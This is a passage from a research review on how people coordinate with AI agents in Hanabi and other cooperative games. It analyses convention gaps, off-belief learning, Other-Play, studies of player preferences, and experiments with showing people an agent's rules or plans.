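| Plays that were certain to succeed | 42.1% | 35.1% | 81.7% |
| Mean score, strict | 18.5 | 7.2 | 10.7 |
| Mean score, partial | 20.3 | 12.1 | 11.7 |

People who played with other people misplayed about a sixth as often as would be expected from the literal content of their hints alone. Casual players would probably show a smaller gap.

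The programs' gap of −0.6 does not show that their hints convey nothing extra, because the gap depends on the risks a player takes as well as on the information in the hints. Four of the seven programs play a card only when it is certain to fit, so their predicted and observed misplay rates are both zero, however much their partners' hints reveal. Two others take moderate risks, and their uncertain plays failed about as often as predicted. The seventh, Flawed, will play a card that has only a one in four chance of fitting. Its plays make the overall gap negative, and without them the gap is +0.1.

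People playing with the 2017 agents had a much larger gap than the program pairs, but their mean score was 3.5 points lower under strict scoring and about the same under partial scoring. The choice of programs also affects this comparison, since every simulated game that ended on a third misplay involved the program Flawed.

### Programs that learn to read more into hints

If the gap reflects what players read into each other's moves, it should be larger for players who read more into them. Testing this requires players who interpret moves in a known way. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) developed a method for training such players, although their aim was to build agents that can cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

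An agent trained by off-belief learning treats the past and the future differently. It interprets all past moves as if a fixed policy had made them, and assumes that everyone will follow the new policy, the one it is learning, from now on. In words, its estimate is:

value of a move = expected points if everyone follows the new policy from here, averaged over the possible deals, with each deal weighted as if the fixed policy had made all past moves

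To train the agent, the program keeps the player's view of the game but redraws the hidden cards to match this assumption, then evaluates the move from there. The agent therefore can't learn to rely on the partner's actual reasons for a hint.

At level 1, the fixed policy moves at random. A random player says "green" for no reason, so the agent learns from the hint that the card is green and almost nothing else. The agent still learns to give useful hints because it expects its partner to act sensibly on the facts. An agent trained only to do well with a random partner would not learn this, since it would have no reason to use hint tokens on a partner who ignores every hint. Hu and colleagues report that level 1 averages 20.92 points with a copy of itself. Two copies of Full average only 17.1, so a pair can play quite well without conventions.

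A level-2 agent assumes that past hints came from a level-1 agent, which shares useful facts and makes sensible moves, rather than from a random player. If a partner passes up a move that looked good, for example, the level-2 agent infers that the partner could see a reason against it. Level 3 builds on level 2 in the same way, and so on.

Hu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy and a fixed amount of randomness in the agent's choices, each step has exactly one solution. Separately trained agents should therefore reach the same policy instead of inventing private codes. They came close in practice when Fukushima and colleagues paired five separately trained level-1 agents with one another. The pairs averaged 20.90 points, compared with 21.09 for an agent paired with a copy of itself.

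They then calculated the gap for one trained agent at each of five levels, using 1,000 self-play games per level.

| Level | Predicted misplay rate | Observed misplay rate | Convention gap | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 | 21.09 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 | 23.45 |
| 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 | 23.97 |
| 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 | 24.05 |
| 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 | 24.16 |

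The gap rises because the higher levels play cards that look riskier on the literal content alone, yet misplay less often than level 1. Fukushima and Puphal traced most of the rise to agents playing a card immediately after a colour hint has touched it. Such plays grow from 18% of all plays at level 1 to 40% at level 5, where they account for about three quarters of the total gap. Based on the literal content, 41.1% of these level 5 plays should fail, but only 0.8% do. The agents have largely learned that a colour hint marks a playable card, which is also how most people would understand "this card is red" on the first turn.

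Under the theory, the gap need not be exactly zero at level 1 or rise with every level. The level-1 agent reads hints literally, but its partner still sees the agent's cards when choosing them. A total near zero can also combine large gaps of opposite sign. When the level-1 agent moved first with a level-5 partner, the overall gap on its own plays was only +0.1, because gaps of −19.5 on cards no hint had touched and +2.5 on cards touched once nearly cancelled out.

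### Conventions that people have and these agents lack

The human pairs had a larger gap than the level-5 agents but averaged far fewer points under strict scoring (18.5 against 24.2), so a larger gap doesn't mean better play. The two groups are broadly similar on the kinds of play that both make often. Fukushima and Puphal found the largest difference in hints meant to get a player to play a card other than the one the hint touches, as in the finesse.

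In 193 cases, a person played a card that had never been hinted, immediately after a colour hint touched a different card. Based only on the literal content of the hints, these plays had an average failure probability of 69.6%, but only 5.7% failed. Level-5 agents rarely make such plays, possibly because the method builds up meaning from a random player's hints, and a random player's hint about one card gives almost no information about whether to play another.

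Fukushima and Puphal also measured how much conventions add to the agents' scores by blocking certain plays. When they stopped level-5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, the average score fell by 2.0 points. The agents often still used the hint's meaning, but a turn later. Forbidding them to play any card that hints had identified only by colour lowered the score by 5.8 points and reduced the gap to +3.5.

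A convention can contribute a lot to the gap and still be easy to replace. The researchers divided the agents' plays into finer categories and blocked the one that contributed most to the gap. This lowered the score by 0.39 points, compared with 0.27 when they blocked the same number of plays at random. Blocking the top eight categories together lowered it by 1.84 points, more than twice the sum of the drops from blocking each separately, because the agents could no longer switch to a substitute. Both agents had trained without these restrictions, so they might have lost less with retraining.

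### The 2017 agents' games

In the recorded games, people took about the same literal risk with all three agents, but the results differed greatly. The last column weights participants equally, rather than plays.

| Partner | Predicted misplay rate | Observed misplay rate | Gap, all plays | Gap, participants weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 | +19.4 |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 | +19.7 |
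| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 | +4.9 |

Fukushima and colleagues also adjusted for the risk of each play, the number of hints on the card and the stage of the game. The adjusted misplay rates were 15.9% with Full, 16.5% with Intentional and 33.6% with Outer.

The figures for all plays could reflect the habits of the two participants who made over half of them. Excluding these two barely changes the pattern, as the gaps are then +23.8 with Full, +21.2 with Intentional and +6.3 with Outer. But the data don't support a ranking of Full and Intentional, because Full is ahead by 3.9 percentage points when plays are weighted equally and behind by 0.3 when participants are.

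Comparing each person's results across agents removes lasting differences in skill between people. Of the 69 people who played with both Full and Outer, 57 had a larger gap with Full, and the average difference was 16.0 percentage points. Of the 64 who played with both Intentional and Outer, 58 had a larger gap with Intentional, and the average difference was 18.8 percentage points. People chose how long to continue, so learning and the order of the games could still have some influence. First games also used five preset decks, which makes the assumption of a fair shuffle less plausible, but the differences from Outer remain when the researchers exclude those games.

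The gap on the agents' own plays shows whether people's hints also conveyed more than their literal content. Full's plays had a literal failure probability of 32.3% but failed 15.4% of the time. This gap of +16.9 percentage points means that people's hints conveyed something extra, provided that Full used only the game record. Intentional almost never played an uncertain card, so its gap of zero can't show whether people's hints to it also conveyed something extra.

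Language models can also supply such hints. Fukushima and colleagues paired a rewritten version of Full with five set-ups of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.6-A3B, in games that stopped after 30 rounds. The gap on Full's plays ranged from +11.8 to +37.8. The models themselves mostly avoided risky plays. GPT-5.4 chose cards that were certain to fit on 96% of its plays, so its own gap is weak evidence of how it would interpret an ambiguous hint.

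### Did people read the intent, or just play the hinted card?

With Full, 57.4% of the cards that hints touched were playable, close to the figure for Intentional and well above the one for Outer. When people played a card on their next move after a hint, the play failed 7.6% of the time with Full, 8.3% with Intentional and 30.8% with Outer.

Outer's hints told people slightly more about their hands than the other two agents' hints did, but were a worse guide to which card to play. Each of Outer's hints touched 1.78 cards on average, compared with 1.52 for the other agents, and ruled out 39.0% of the remaining identities across the player's hand, compared with 36.5% for Full and 36.2% for Intentional. On the touched cards alone, however, Outer's hints ruled out a smaller share.

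People don't seem to have become more cautious with Outer's hints. They played a card after 59.7% of Outer's hints and 56.1% of Intentional's. If they had recognised that Outer's hints were often aimless, they would probably have acted on fewer of them. The similar rates, together with the similar literal risk, suggest that people treated the two agents' hints similarly and that Intentional's were safer to follow.

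For every turn on which someone played a card, Fukushima and colleagues checked what would have happened if the player had chosen the most recently hinted card, or the newest one if the hint touched several cards.

| | Card people played: misplay rate | Most recently hinted card: misplay rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | 5.3% | 26.7% |
| People with Full | 14.4% | 17.2% |
| People with Intentional | 17.6% | 19.8% |
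| People with Outer | 34.4% | 39.8% |

With Intentional, people's own choices beat this rule by only about two percentage points. The rule also reproduces Intentional's whole advantage over Outer. Its misplay rate is 20 percentage points lower with Intentional than with Outer, while the rate for people's actual choices is 17 points lower. Someone who followed the rule without thinking about the agent's purpose could therefore have benefited just as much. However, the comparison keeps people's own decisions about *when* to play, which may have involved more thought, and the rule does worse if it picks the oldest of several touched cards.

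In human pairs, the rule failed five times as often as the players did. Of the cards touched by the players' hints, 44.9% were playable, close to the 43.5% for Outer's hints, but the players were far better at telling which ones to play. Shared conventions are a likely reason, although these players also differed from the 2017 participants in experience and knew they were playing with people.

Knowing such conventions may even be a handicap with an agent that doesn't share them. People playing with Intentional played 390 cards that no hint had touched, and 87.4% of these plays failed, compared with the 73.0% predicted from the hints' literal content. These failures account for about 340 of the 903 misplays people made with this agent. Because Intentional prefers to hint playable cards, a card it hasn't hinted is less likely to be playable than the literal content suggests. Some of these players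 may have mistakenly inferred a finesse, and others may have been guessing, but the records don't show which.

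## Whether people score better with partners they understand, or only prefer them

The game records can't show whether people in the 2017 experiment understood Intentional or just played the cards it pointed at. Other researchers have asked players how well they understood a partner and compared the answers with the scores. Much of this work involves agents trained with Other-Play, a method meant to prepare them for partners they have never met.

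### How Other-Play discourages private codes

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, explain the idea with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever without talking, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Programs that train together can settle on any of the nine and score 1 point every time. Strangers have no way to agree on one of the nine, so if they choose among them at random, they average about 0.11 points. They can score 0.9 every time if both pull the tenth lever, which is the only one that stands out.

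Self-play training has no reason to favour the 0.9 lever. Other-Play does, because the agent practises with a copy of itself that has its labels shuffled:

Other-Play score = average points with a relabelled copy, over all relabellings that leave the game unchanged

In Hanabi, the labels are the five colours, which can be rearranged in 120 ways. In every training game, each player sees the colours in its own random arrangement. If an agent starts using "red" to mean "discard your first card", its partner may see the same hint as "green", so the code fails. The hint's ordinary meaning still works, because the cards and stacks are recoloured in the same way as the hint.

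Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, then paired agents that had trained separately by the same method. In two of the methods, the agents also practised predicting whether each card was playable, discardable or unknown.

| Training method | Mean score in self-play | Mean score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
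| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-Play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Some private codes survive the shuffling. One Other-Play agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are arranged. Codes based on ranks can survive too, because the training shuffles only colours. More generally, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that several strategies can be equally good under Other-Play but incompatible with one another, and that the method doesn't choose between them consistently.

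Other-Play also doesn't reward an agent for playing as a person would. It is the best method for an agent whose partner also uses it, but people learn the game in other ways. Hu and colleagues found that one of their agents tended to use colour hints to tell its partner to save a card, or as the first half of a message that a rank hint would complete. They considered this easy to understand, though unusual among experienced players. Someone who takes "this card is red" as a signal to play the card would still misread the hint.

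### Similar scores, clear preferences

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, expected people to score higher with an Other-Play agent than with a rule-based one, and to prefer it. The rule-based agent was SmartBot, a program by Arthur O'Dwyer that averages about 23 points when it plays with a copy of itself. After a practice game, 29 people each played three games with each agent, without knowing which was which. The order of the agents varied between participants.

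The analysis found no difference in score between the two agents (p = 0.709), though a study of this size could easily miss a modest one. But when participants compared the agents at the end, they favoured SmartBot on seven of eight questions. They preferred it, trusted it more, understood it better, felt better understood by it and found it more reliable. They also thought it played better and understood the game better.

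Participants disagreed only about which agent took more mental effort. Comments suggest that some thought the Other-Play agent took little effort because they had given up on it. One complained of giving it information "and he just throws it away". MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers worked, reports that another participant got a headache from the stress of the agent's bad play.

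Being rule-based doesn't make SmartBot an intentional agent, since Outer is also rule-based and isn't one. Participants never saw SmartBot's rules, so they could only judge it by its moves. Siu and colleagues tested one hand-written agent and one learned agent. They didn't test Intentional because they had no readily available implementation, so their result doesn't show how people would rate an agent that chooses hints by intent.

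Understanding, liking and good play might go together for at least three reasons. Understanding a partner may help people play better, even if this study was too small to detect it. Success may make people feel that they understood their partner. Or an agent with familiar habits may be easier both to understand and to play with.

### Does success make a partner seem understandable?

Several of the best players in the 2021 study preferred SmartBot even though they scored more with the Other-Play agent, so success doesn't explain their preference. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play. Over three games, they totalled 57, 68 and 70 points with it, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. The participant with the highest total across both agents also scored more with Other-Play (68 against 54) but preferred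 SmartBot.

Four people are too few to establish a general rule, but ratings in the rest of the group were also only weakly related to the score. People who scored higher were slightly more likely to say that the team was playing well (r = 0.28). Their ratings of how well the agent was playing did not correlate significantly with the score.

The same group then ran a much larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025). They analysed the games and ratings of 241 people, who each played four games with one agent and four with another. The first game with each agent was practice. Participants earned an extra dollar for every point of their average score, which gave them a good reason to value a partner that helped them score.

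The eight agents were two rule-based programs (SmartBot and HolmesBot), an agent that moved at random, an Other-Play agent, an agent trained by a related method called Any-Play, and three agents trained by off-belief learning (levels 1, 2 and 4). After each set of games, participants rated six statements about teamwork, trust, predictability, mutual understanding and how well the team would do in future. The researchers added these up to get a teamwork rating, then tested which properties of the agents predicted it.

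| Property | Correlation with teamwork rating, all agents | Without the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the human partner | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with other kinds of programs | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Variety of moves | −0.09 | 0.30 |
| Dependence of each move on the previous one (fitted with a curve) | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Playing cards known to be playable | 0.42 | 0.17 |
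| Discarding cards known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |

A correlation of 0.20 means the score accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings. Even with the random agent included, it accounts for only 12%. Success may therefore explain part of why people rate a partner highly, but apparently only a small part.

It is less clear that the other properties matter more. Each person has their own score, but a property such as variety of moves has only one value per agent, so there are only seven values without the random agent. The three off-belief agents had the most varied play of the seven and were also among the best liked, which may explain the correlation with variety even if people liked them for another reason. The curve for dependence between moves is even less reliable, because a curve with three adjustable parameters can fit seven agents quite easily.

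The paper also reports that discarding known playable cards 1% more often "causes" a 9-point drop in the teamwork rating, which runs from 0 to 35. But the seven agents' rates all lie between about 0% and 0.5%, so this figure extends the trend well beyond the data. The paper also treats a correlation as a cause.

More direct evidence came from a button that people could press whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable. Of the presses after the agent played a card, 43% concerned a card it should have known was unplayable. Of the presses after a discard, 13% concerned a card it should have known was playable. People therefore notice plain mistakes, though many of their complaints were about something else. A few such mistakes could spoil someone's opinion of an agent even in a high-scoring game, which might explain why some participants did best with Other-Play and still disliked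 it.

The teamwork rating can't show whether people preferred the agents they understood, because it includes understanding, trust and predictability.

### Rating a partner's cooperativity

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) introduces two questionnaires for this kind of research. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements about a partner, for example that it made its goals clear, reacted predictably or was dependable. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements about the team, the person's own contribution and the partner's. People rate each statement from 1 to 6.

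The researchers tested the scales in Hanabi by having 94 students play two games with each of three partners: another student, a rule-based agent called Piers, and a learned agent called Rainbow, which had trained with Piers. Piers comes from the same group as IGGI, and its rules draw on how people play.

| | Human | Piers | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
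| Teaming perception | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Own contribution (part of teaming perception) | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The gap in cooperativity between Piers and Rainbow is very large, at 1.22 standard deviations, while the gap between Piers and the human partners is only 0.23. Participants learned whether their partner had been a person or a program before they filled in the questionnaires. This may have raised the human partners' ratings, but it shouldn't have affected the comparison between the two programs.

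The study doesn't report game scores, so it doesn't show that people cooperate better with an agent they can read. Rainbow had learned with a single partner, and Attig and colleagues note that such agents usually make more mistakes and lose more games with anyone else. People may have given Rainbow low ratings because it played badly.

The correlations between questionnaires don't settle this either. Ratings of the agent's cooperativity correlated strongly with how transparent and predictable people found it (0.76 for Piers and 0.62 for Rainbow), but some of the statements on the two questionnaires are nearly the same. Cooperativity ratings correlated just as strongly with how competent the agent seemed (0.76 and 0.67), as one would expect if people judged their partners mainly by how well those partners played.

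A bad mood after a bad game doesn't explain people's low ratings of Rainbow. It should have lowered their ratings of their own contribution too, but people didn't rate themselves lower after playing with Rainbow. Those who thought Rainbow less competent tended to rate their own contribution higher (a correlation of −0.36), so they seem to have blamed the agent.

### Familiar habits and unwritten rules

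Hanabi players have many expectations of each other that aren't on the rule sheet. Siu and colleagues (2025) give two examples: a hint about a playable card that a player has just drawn means "play it now", and players discard the oldest card they have had no hint about. *The Hidden Rules of Hanabi* (Sidji, Smith and Rogerson, 2023) examines such rules as part of an account of how people outperform AI agents.

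These rules are flexible. *the depth of hanabi* (2023), an experienced player's blog post, quotes a strategy guide's warning not to treat conventions as laws that players must always follow. Many players also agree on conventions before a game and discuss afterwards what went wrong. An agent in an experiment can do neither, so a person who doesn't understand one of its moves can't ask about it.

If people dislike agents that break these unwritten rules, people who know the rules better should dislike them more. The 2021 study supports this. Its 19 more experienced players rated the Other-Play agent more than one standard deviation lower than the 10 less experienced players did on teamwork, comfort, and how well they and the agent understood each other. The two groups' ratings of SmartBot did not differ significantly. SmartBot follows common human conventions, so experienced players could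 probably use what they knew when playing with it.

The evidence that familiarity also raised players' scores is weaker. More experienced players scored slightly higher with SmartBot (r = 0.25), but the correlation between experience and score was not significant with Other-Play (r = 0.19). Siu and colleagues suggest that an unpredictable partner prevents experts from using their knowledge. The difference between the two correlations could easily be chance, so it doesn't support this explanation.

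Experience might also explain why the two studies conflict. In 2025, people gave SmartBot and the Other-Play agent similar teamwork ratings. Siu and colleagues present this as largely consistent with their earlier work, but in 2021 people had clearly preferred SmartBot. Most participants in the later study knew little about Hanabi, with only 93 of the 241 rating their familiarity at 4 or more out of 7. In 2021, the less experienced players had also rated the two agents about equally. The questions differed too. The clearest preferences in 2021 came from asking people to compare the two agents directly, and few people in the later study played with both.

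An agent doesn't have to learn from people to be well liked. The off-belief agents trained without any human games, yet were among the best rated in 2025. Their play may still have seemed familiar, since the higher levels use colour hints much as people do. Level 1 has few conventions for people to misread.

A study of a game other than Hanabi varied an agent's similarity to people more precisely. In *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies*, bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues (2026) had 62 students play a video game in which a person and an agent herd three to five animals into a circle. The three agents differed only in how they chose which animal to chase next. The first followed rules derived from human players, such as starting with the farther of two animals that are nearly in line with the circle and collecting the nearer one on the way. The second had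 learned by playing alongside the first, and the third had learned by self-play.

The researchers compared each agent's choices and paths with those of people who had played the same game with a human partner. The rule-based agent was the most similar, which is unsurprising because its rules came from human play. The self-play agent was the least similar. The type of agent accounted for about half of the relevant variation in both measures (partial η² of 0.49 for choices and 0.55 for paths).

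The students behaved much the same whichever agent they played with (partial η² of 0.06 and 0.03, neither significant), except with five animals, when those paired with the rule-based agent made more typical choices than those paired with the agent that had learned alongside it. Students paired with the self-play agent did not differ from either group, although their agent was the least human-like. Familiar behaviour in an agent therefore had little effect on how people played. The study didn't compare how quickly the teams finished or ask which agent people preferred, so it can't show whether people do better with a familiar agent or like it more.

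Agents that imitate people would help test the role of familiarity in Hanabi. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) presents agents trained on 101,096 two-player games from hanab.live, then improved through reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from human style. They are meant to replace human partners when researchers test other agents. But they can't report whether they understood a partner, and Siu and colleagues doubt that agents trained on human games capture what happens when a person loses trust during play.

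### Does understanding raise the score?

The best evidence that people score better with partners they understand comes from the original test of Other-Play with people. Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with an agent trained by self-play. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent.

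| | Other-Play agent | Self-play agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score (partial scoring) | 15.75 | 9.15 |
| Games that ended on a third misplay | 45% | 85% |

The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, worse on three and equally well on two (p = 0.004). But the self-play agent was no weaker in general, averaging 23.99 points with a copy of itself and 20.99 with agents trained separately by the same method. Private conventions are therefore a likely cause of its poor results with people.

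Hu and colleagues did not ask participants how well they understood either agent. People may have scored higher with Other-Play because they understood its intentions, or only because its hints misled them less often. The comparison between Intentional and Outer does not distinguish between these explanations either.

The 2025 study measured understanding only as part of its teamwork rating. People rated the off-belief agents higher than the Other-Play and Any-Play agents, and also scored more with them. This could mean that understanding helps people play well, or that the off-belief agents were simply better partners and people rated them accordingly.

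In the 2021 study, people understood SmartBot better than the Other-Play agent but scored no better with it. Understanding may still have helped their scores, because SmartBot may have been the weaker partner in other respects. In the 2025 paper, it averaged 10.4 points with other kinds of programs, compared with 16.4 for the Other-Play agent. If SmartBot started with a similar disadvantage and still matched Other-Play with people, being easier to understand may have made up the difference. However, the 2025 comparison probably overstates Other-Play's advantage, because many of the other programs had learned by closely related methods.

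The 2021 study was also short. Participants had only three games to work out an unfamiliar agent's habits, and they were still learning, since they scored higher in their second set of games than in their first. With more practice, they might have learned to use the Other-Play agent's hints and scored higher with it. But some had already stopped trying, and more practice would not have helped those who no longer acted on the hints.

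## Showing people the agent's rules, plans or reasons

The people who preferred the rule-based agent SmartBot could learn about it only from its moves in Hanabi. In games that restrict communication less, a designer can also show an agent's rules on the screen, have the agent announce its plans, or let people ask for explanations, though each of these gives people extra work.

| What people see | How the designer produces it | What people have to do |
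|---|---|---|
| Decision rules | Builds the agent from if-then rules and displays them | Find the rule that applies and work out the agent's next action |
| Announced plans | Has the agent's planner send the moves it would like from its partner | Check the plan against what they know, then follow it or object |
| Explanations on request | Runs the agent many times and summarises the records with a separate program | Ask a useful question and apply the answer to the situation at hand |

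### Reading rules while playing

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues put an agent's rules on the screen in Minecraft. A person and the agent had to build a house from 89 parts as quickly as possible. The agent could gather materials and craft some of the parts, but only the person could build. The agent used two small decision trees, each with four possible outcomes. It used one to guess what the person was doing and the other to choose its own action based on that guess.

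The researchers compared three displays. The first showed only the agent's view of the game, the second added a short phrase giving the trees' current output, and the third added the full trees with the active path highlighted. In one experiment, 48 people watched the game and answered questions every two minutes. Both the phrase and the trees helped people understand how the agent was deciding, but only those who saw the trees were better at predicting what it would do next than those given no explanation.

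In another experiment, 30 people did the building themselves. They first built the house alone, then once with each display in random order. All had at least 20 hours of experience with Minecraft, but their times for building alone fell into two distinct groups. The 13 slower builders, whom the researchers call novices, finished sooner with the short phrase than with either the trees or no explanation. The 17 faster builders, the experts, took longer with explanations than without. They were also slower when they saw both trees than when they saw only the one that chose the agent's action.

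The trees had helped people predict the agent when they were only watching it, but didn't help anyone build a house faster. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the explanations distracted the experts, who may already have expected most of what this cooperative agent did. The researchers divided participants into novices and experts after seeing the data, and both groups were small, so the difference between them needs to be tested again with a new sample.

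Participants nevertheless rated the agent with visible trees as more intelligent, closer to them and a better teammate than the agent with no explanation. The researchers had told them they would play with three different agents, but all three ran the same program, so the display alone raised the ratings. The pattern was similar for experts, even though the explanations had slowed them down. Seeing an agent's rules can evidently make people think more highly of it without helping them work better with it.

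### Reading and rewriting rules between rounds

If the trees failed because people had no time to study them, they should work better when people can read them between rounds. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, tested this in a version of Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soups together. Fifty people played four rounds in each of two kitchens. In one kitchen, a barrier forced the players to pass items to each other. In the other, they could work separately but earned more points for soups with mixed ingredients, which called for cooperation.

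The researchers assigned ten people to each of five groups:

| Agent | What happened between rounds |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | The person could rewrite the tree |
| Decision tree | The agent retrained for five minutes on the recent play, then showed its new tree |
| Decision tree | The person looked at the tree |
| The same decision tree | The person saw nothing of it |
| Neural network | The person saw nothing of it |

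The cleanest test of readability compares the groups that did and did not see the same fixed tree. Seeing the tree had no measurable benefit. The trees were small enough to follow, with only two or three outcomes after simplification. But with ten people per group, the comparison could reliably detect only a very large effect, of roughly 1.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

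People who could rewrite the tree did better than both of these groups in the kitchen where cooperation was optional. Those who knew decision trees well also improved more over the rounds there. But rewriting the tree changes the agent, so these results don't show that understanding the agent made people better partners for it. Someone who noticed that the agent never passed ingredients could add a rule to make it pass them, but could do little about it just by looking at the tree.

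The neural network scored best overall, although its lead over the group that rewrote the tree was not significant in the optional kitchen. It was already the stronger agent in simulations with its training partner, averaging 403 points in the first kitchen and 295 in the second, compared with 315 and 171 for the tree. Its lead reflects the difficulty of training good trees more than any disadvantage of being readable. In the optional kitchen, two programs following a simple hand-written strategy of sharing ingredients scored 408, far more than any of the human teams.

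### Turning a language model's reasoning into rules

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, have a language model write the tree instead of training one by trial and error. Their method, Co-π-tree, repeats five steps:

1. The model, GPT-4o, writes one set of rules for predicting the partner's action and another for choosing the agent's own action in light of that prediction.
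2. The model translates both sets into Python code.
3. The code plays Overcooked with a partner program, and the system records each situation, the chosen action and whether the agent could carry it out.
4. If the score equals or beats the best so far, the new rules replace the old ones. Otherwise the system returns to the old ones.
5. The model reads the record, picks out a rule that did harm and suggests a change for the next attempt.

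After ten rounds, the agent plays by the finished code and no longer queries the language model. Its decisions take 97.1% less time than the average for two agents that query a language model during play. This matters because a slow agent would keep its partner waiting.

With other programs as partners, the agent earned 35.4% more reward than the average of eight other methods, several of which were weak. It earned about 6% more than CausalPlan, the strongest of the eight, across all kitchens and positions.

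Zhang and colleagues also had 20 volunteers play with the agent and two variants of it. One variant had no rules for predicting the partner, and the other had them but did not use the predictions when choosing actions. The full version had the highest average reward in all five kitchens, though not every difference was significant. The volunteers didn't play with any of the eight other methods, so the 35.4% figure applies only to teams of programs.

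These results measure how well the agent plays, not whether people can understand it. The study protocol has no step in which volunteers read the rules, predict the agent's actions or say how well they understood it. The gain with people probably comes from the agent predicting its partner, which an unreadable neural network might do just as well.

The case for calling the tree interpretable rests on its form and an example. In one kitchen, the original rules sent the agent for a dish whenever soup was ready and its hands were empty, even if a pot still had room for onions. The language model found and changed this rule. After this and two other repairs, the average score rose from 160.0 to 186.7. The example shows that the model, not necessarily a person, could find and revise individual rules. This repair's contribution is unclear because the paper describes the kitchen as having one pot,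 which could hardly contain finished soup and still have room for onions.

The rules are also harder to follow than a reader might expect of a tree. Several apply when the agent's hands are empty, depending on the state of the pots or what the partner seems to be doing. More than one can apply at once, so the reader would have to know which takes priority.

On the other hand, the rules accurately describe what the agent does, because the code that implements them chooses its actions. But separate code decides which pot or counter the agent will use and how it will get there, so a partner who has read every rule may still not know which way it will turn.

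### Announcing plans during play

With a plan, people don't have to apply rules, because the plan covers only the next move or moves. Researchers have tested this in *Gnomes at Night*, a board game in which two players move a single token through a maze. Each player sees only the walls on their own side and can move the token wherever those walls allow, so one player may be able to pass where the other can't.

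Chen, Fried and Topcu (2024), in *Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication*, used a version in which the players took turns making one move each and only one of them could see the treasure. The agent simulated many ways the game could continue, then chose its own move and the move it wanted the person to make next. It requested the person's move in a message such as "Can you move right?" A language model assigned each reply one of nine labels, such as a direction or a refusal. If the person refused a move, the agent no longer planned on them making that move from that square. If the person asked for a move that a wall made impossible, the agent told them about the wall.

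The 150 participants played with another person, with this agent or with a mute version of it. Teams with the talking agent needed significantly fewer turns than teams with the mute one, and did better in four of the five rounds. In the other round, a long wall on the person's side cut off the treasure. Chen and colleagues suspect that the players needed to agree on a longer route, which requests for single moves couldn't convey.

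The experiment shows that talking helped, but it doesn't show that announcing intentions did. Both players also learned from messages about walls they couldn't see, and the person could make requests of the agent. The mute version allowed none of this.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) replaced the single requests with paths in *Human-Agent Coordination in Games under Incomplete Information via Multi-Step Intent*. Each player could now make several moves before handing over control, and could mark the squares they wanted the other to visit next. The agent chooses the path to the goal with the fewest points. Every move adds 1 point, and a move through a possible wall on the partner's side adds up to 10 more, depending on how likely the wall is. The agent estimates this likelihood from the partner's moves and not from messages, which a program can misread.

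The agent follows the person's path by adding a bonus for each marked square. The last square is worth 1 point, the one before it λ, the one before that λ², and so on, where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.8, the four squares of a path are worth 0.51, 0.64, 0.8 and 1. Following the whole path gains the agent 2.95 points and loses it 1 point for each of the four moves, for a total of −1.05. A two-move shortcut that misses the first three squares totals 1 − 2 = −1, so it scores slightly higher. These totals leave out a small discount on later points. The agent thus treats the path as a strong suggestion and may leave it when it has information the person lacks.

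Eighteen students played three games with each of three agents. One followed a shortest-path rule, one used the person's next marked square only to break ties, and one used the whole path as described above.

| | Shortest-path rule | Next square as tie-breaker | Whole path as bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games that reached the goal | 21 of 54 | 28 of 54 | 31 of 54 |
| Median number of steps | 104.5 | 114.5 | 103 |
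| Median number of handovers | 38.5 | 31.5 | 26.5 |

The paper reports no significance tests for these results, and the difference of three games between the last two agents could easily be due to chance. The agents differed mainly in how they used the person's plan, and all of them showed their own, so the study can't show whether seeing the agent's plan helped anyone.

In their comments, many participants said they valued the explainability of the agent that used whole paths, even when they didn't notice better results. They became frustrated when an agent seemed to ignore the path they had marked. Some also used the markings in a way the designers had not planned, outlining a closed room to show that they were stuck in it.

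### Answering questions about a team of agents

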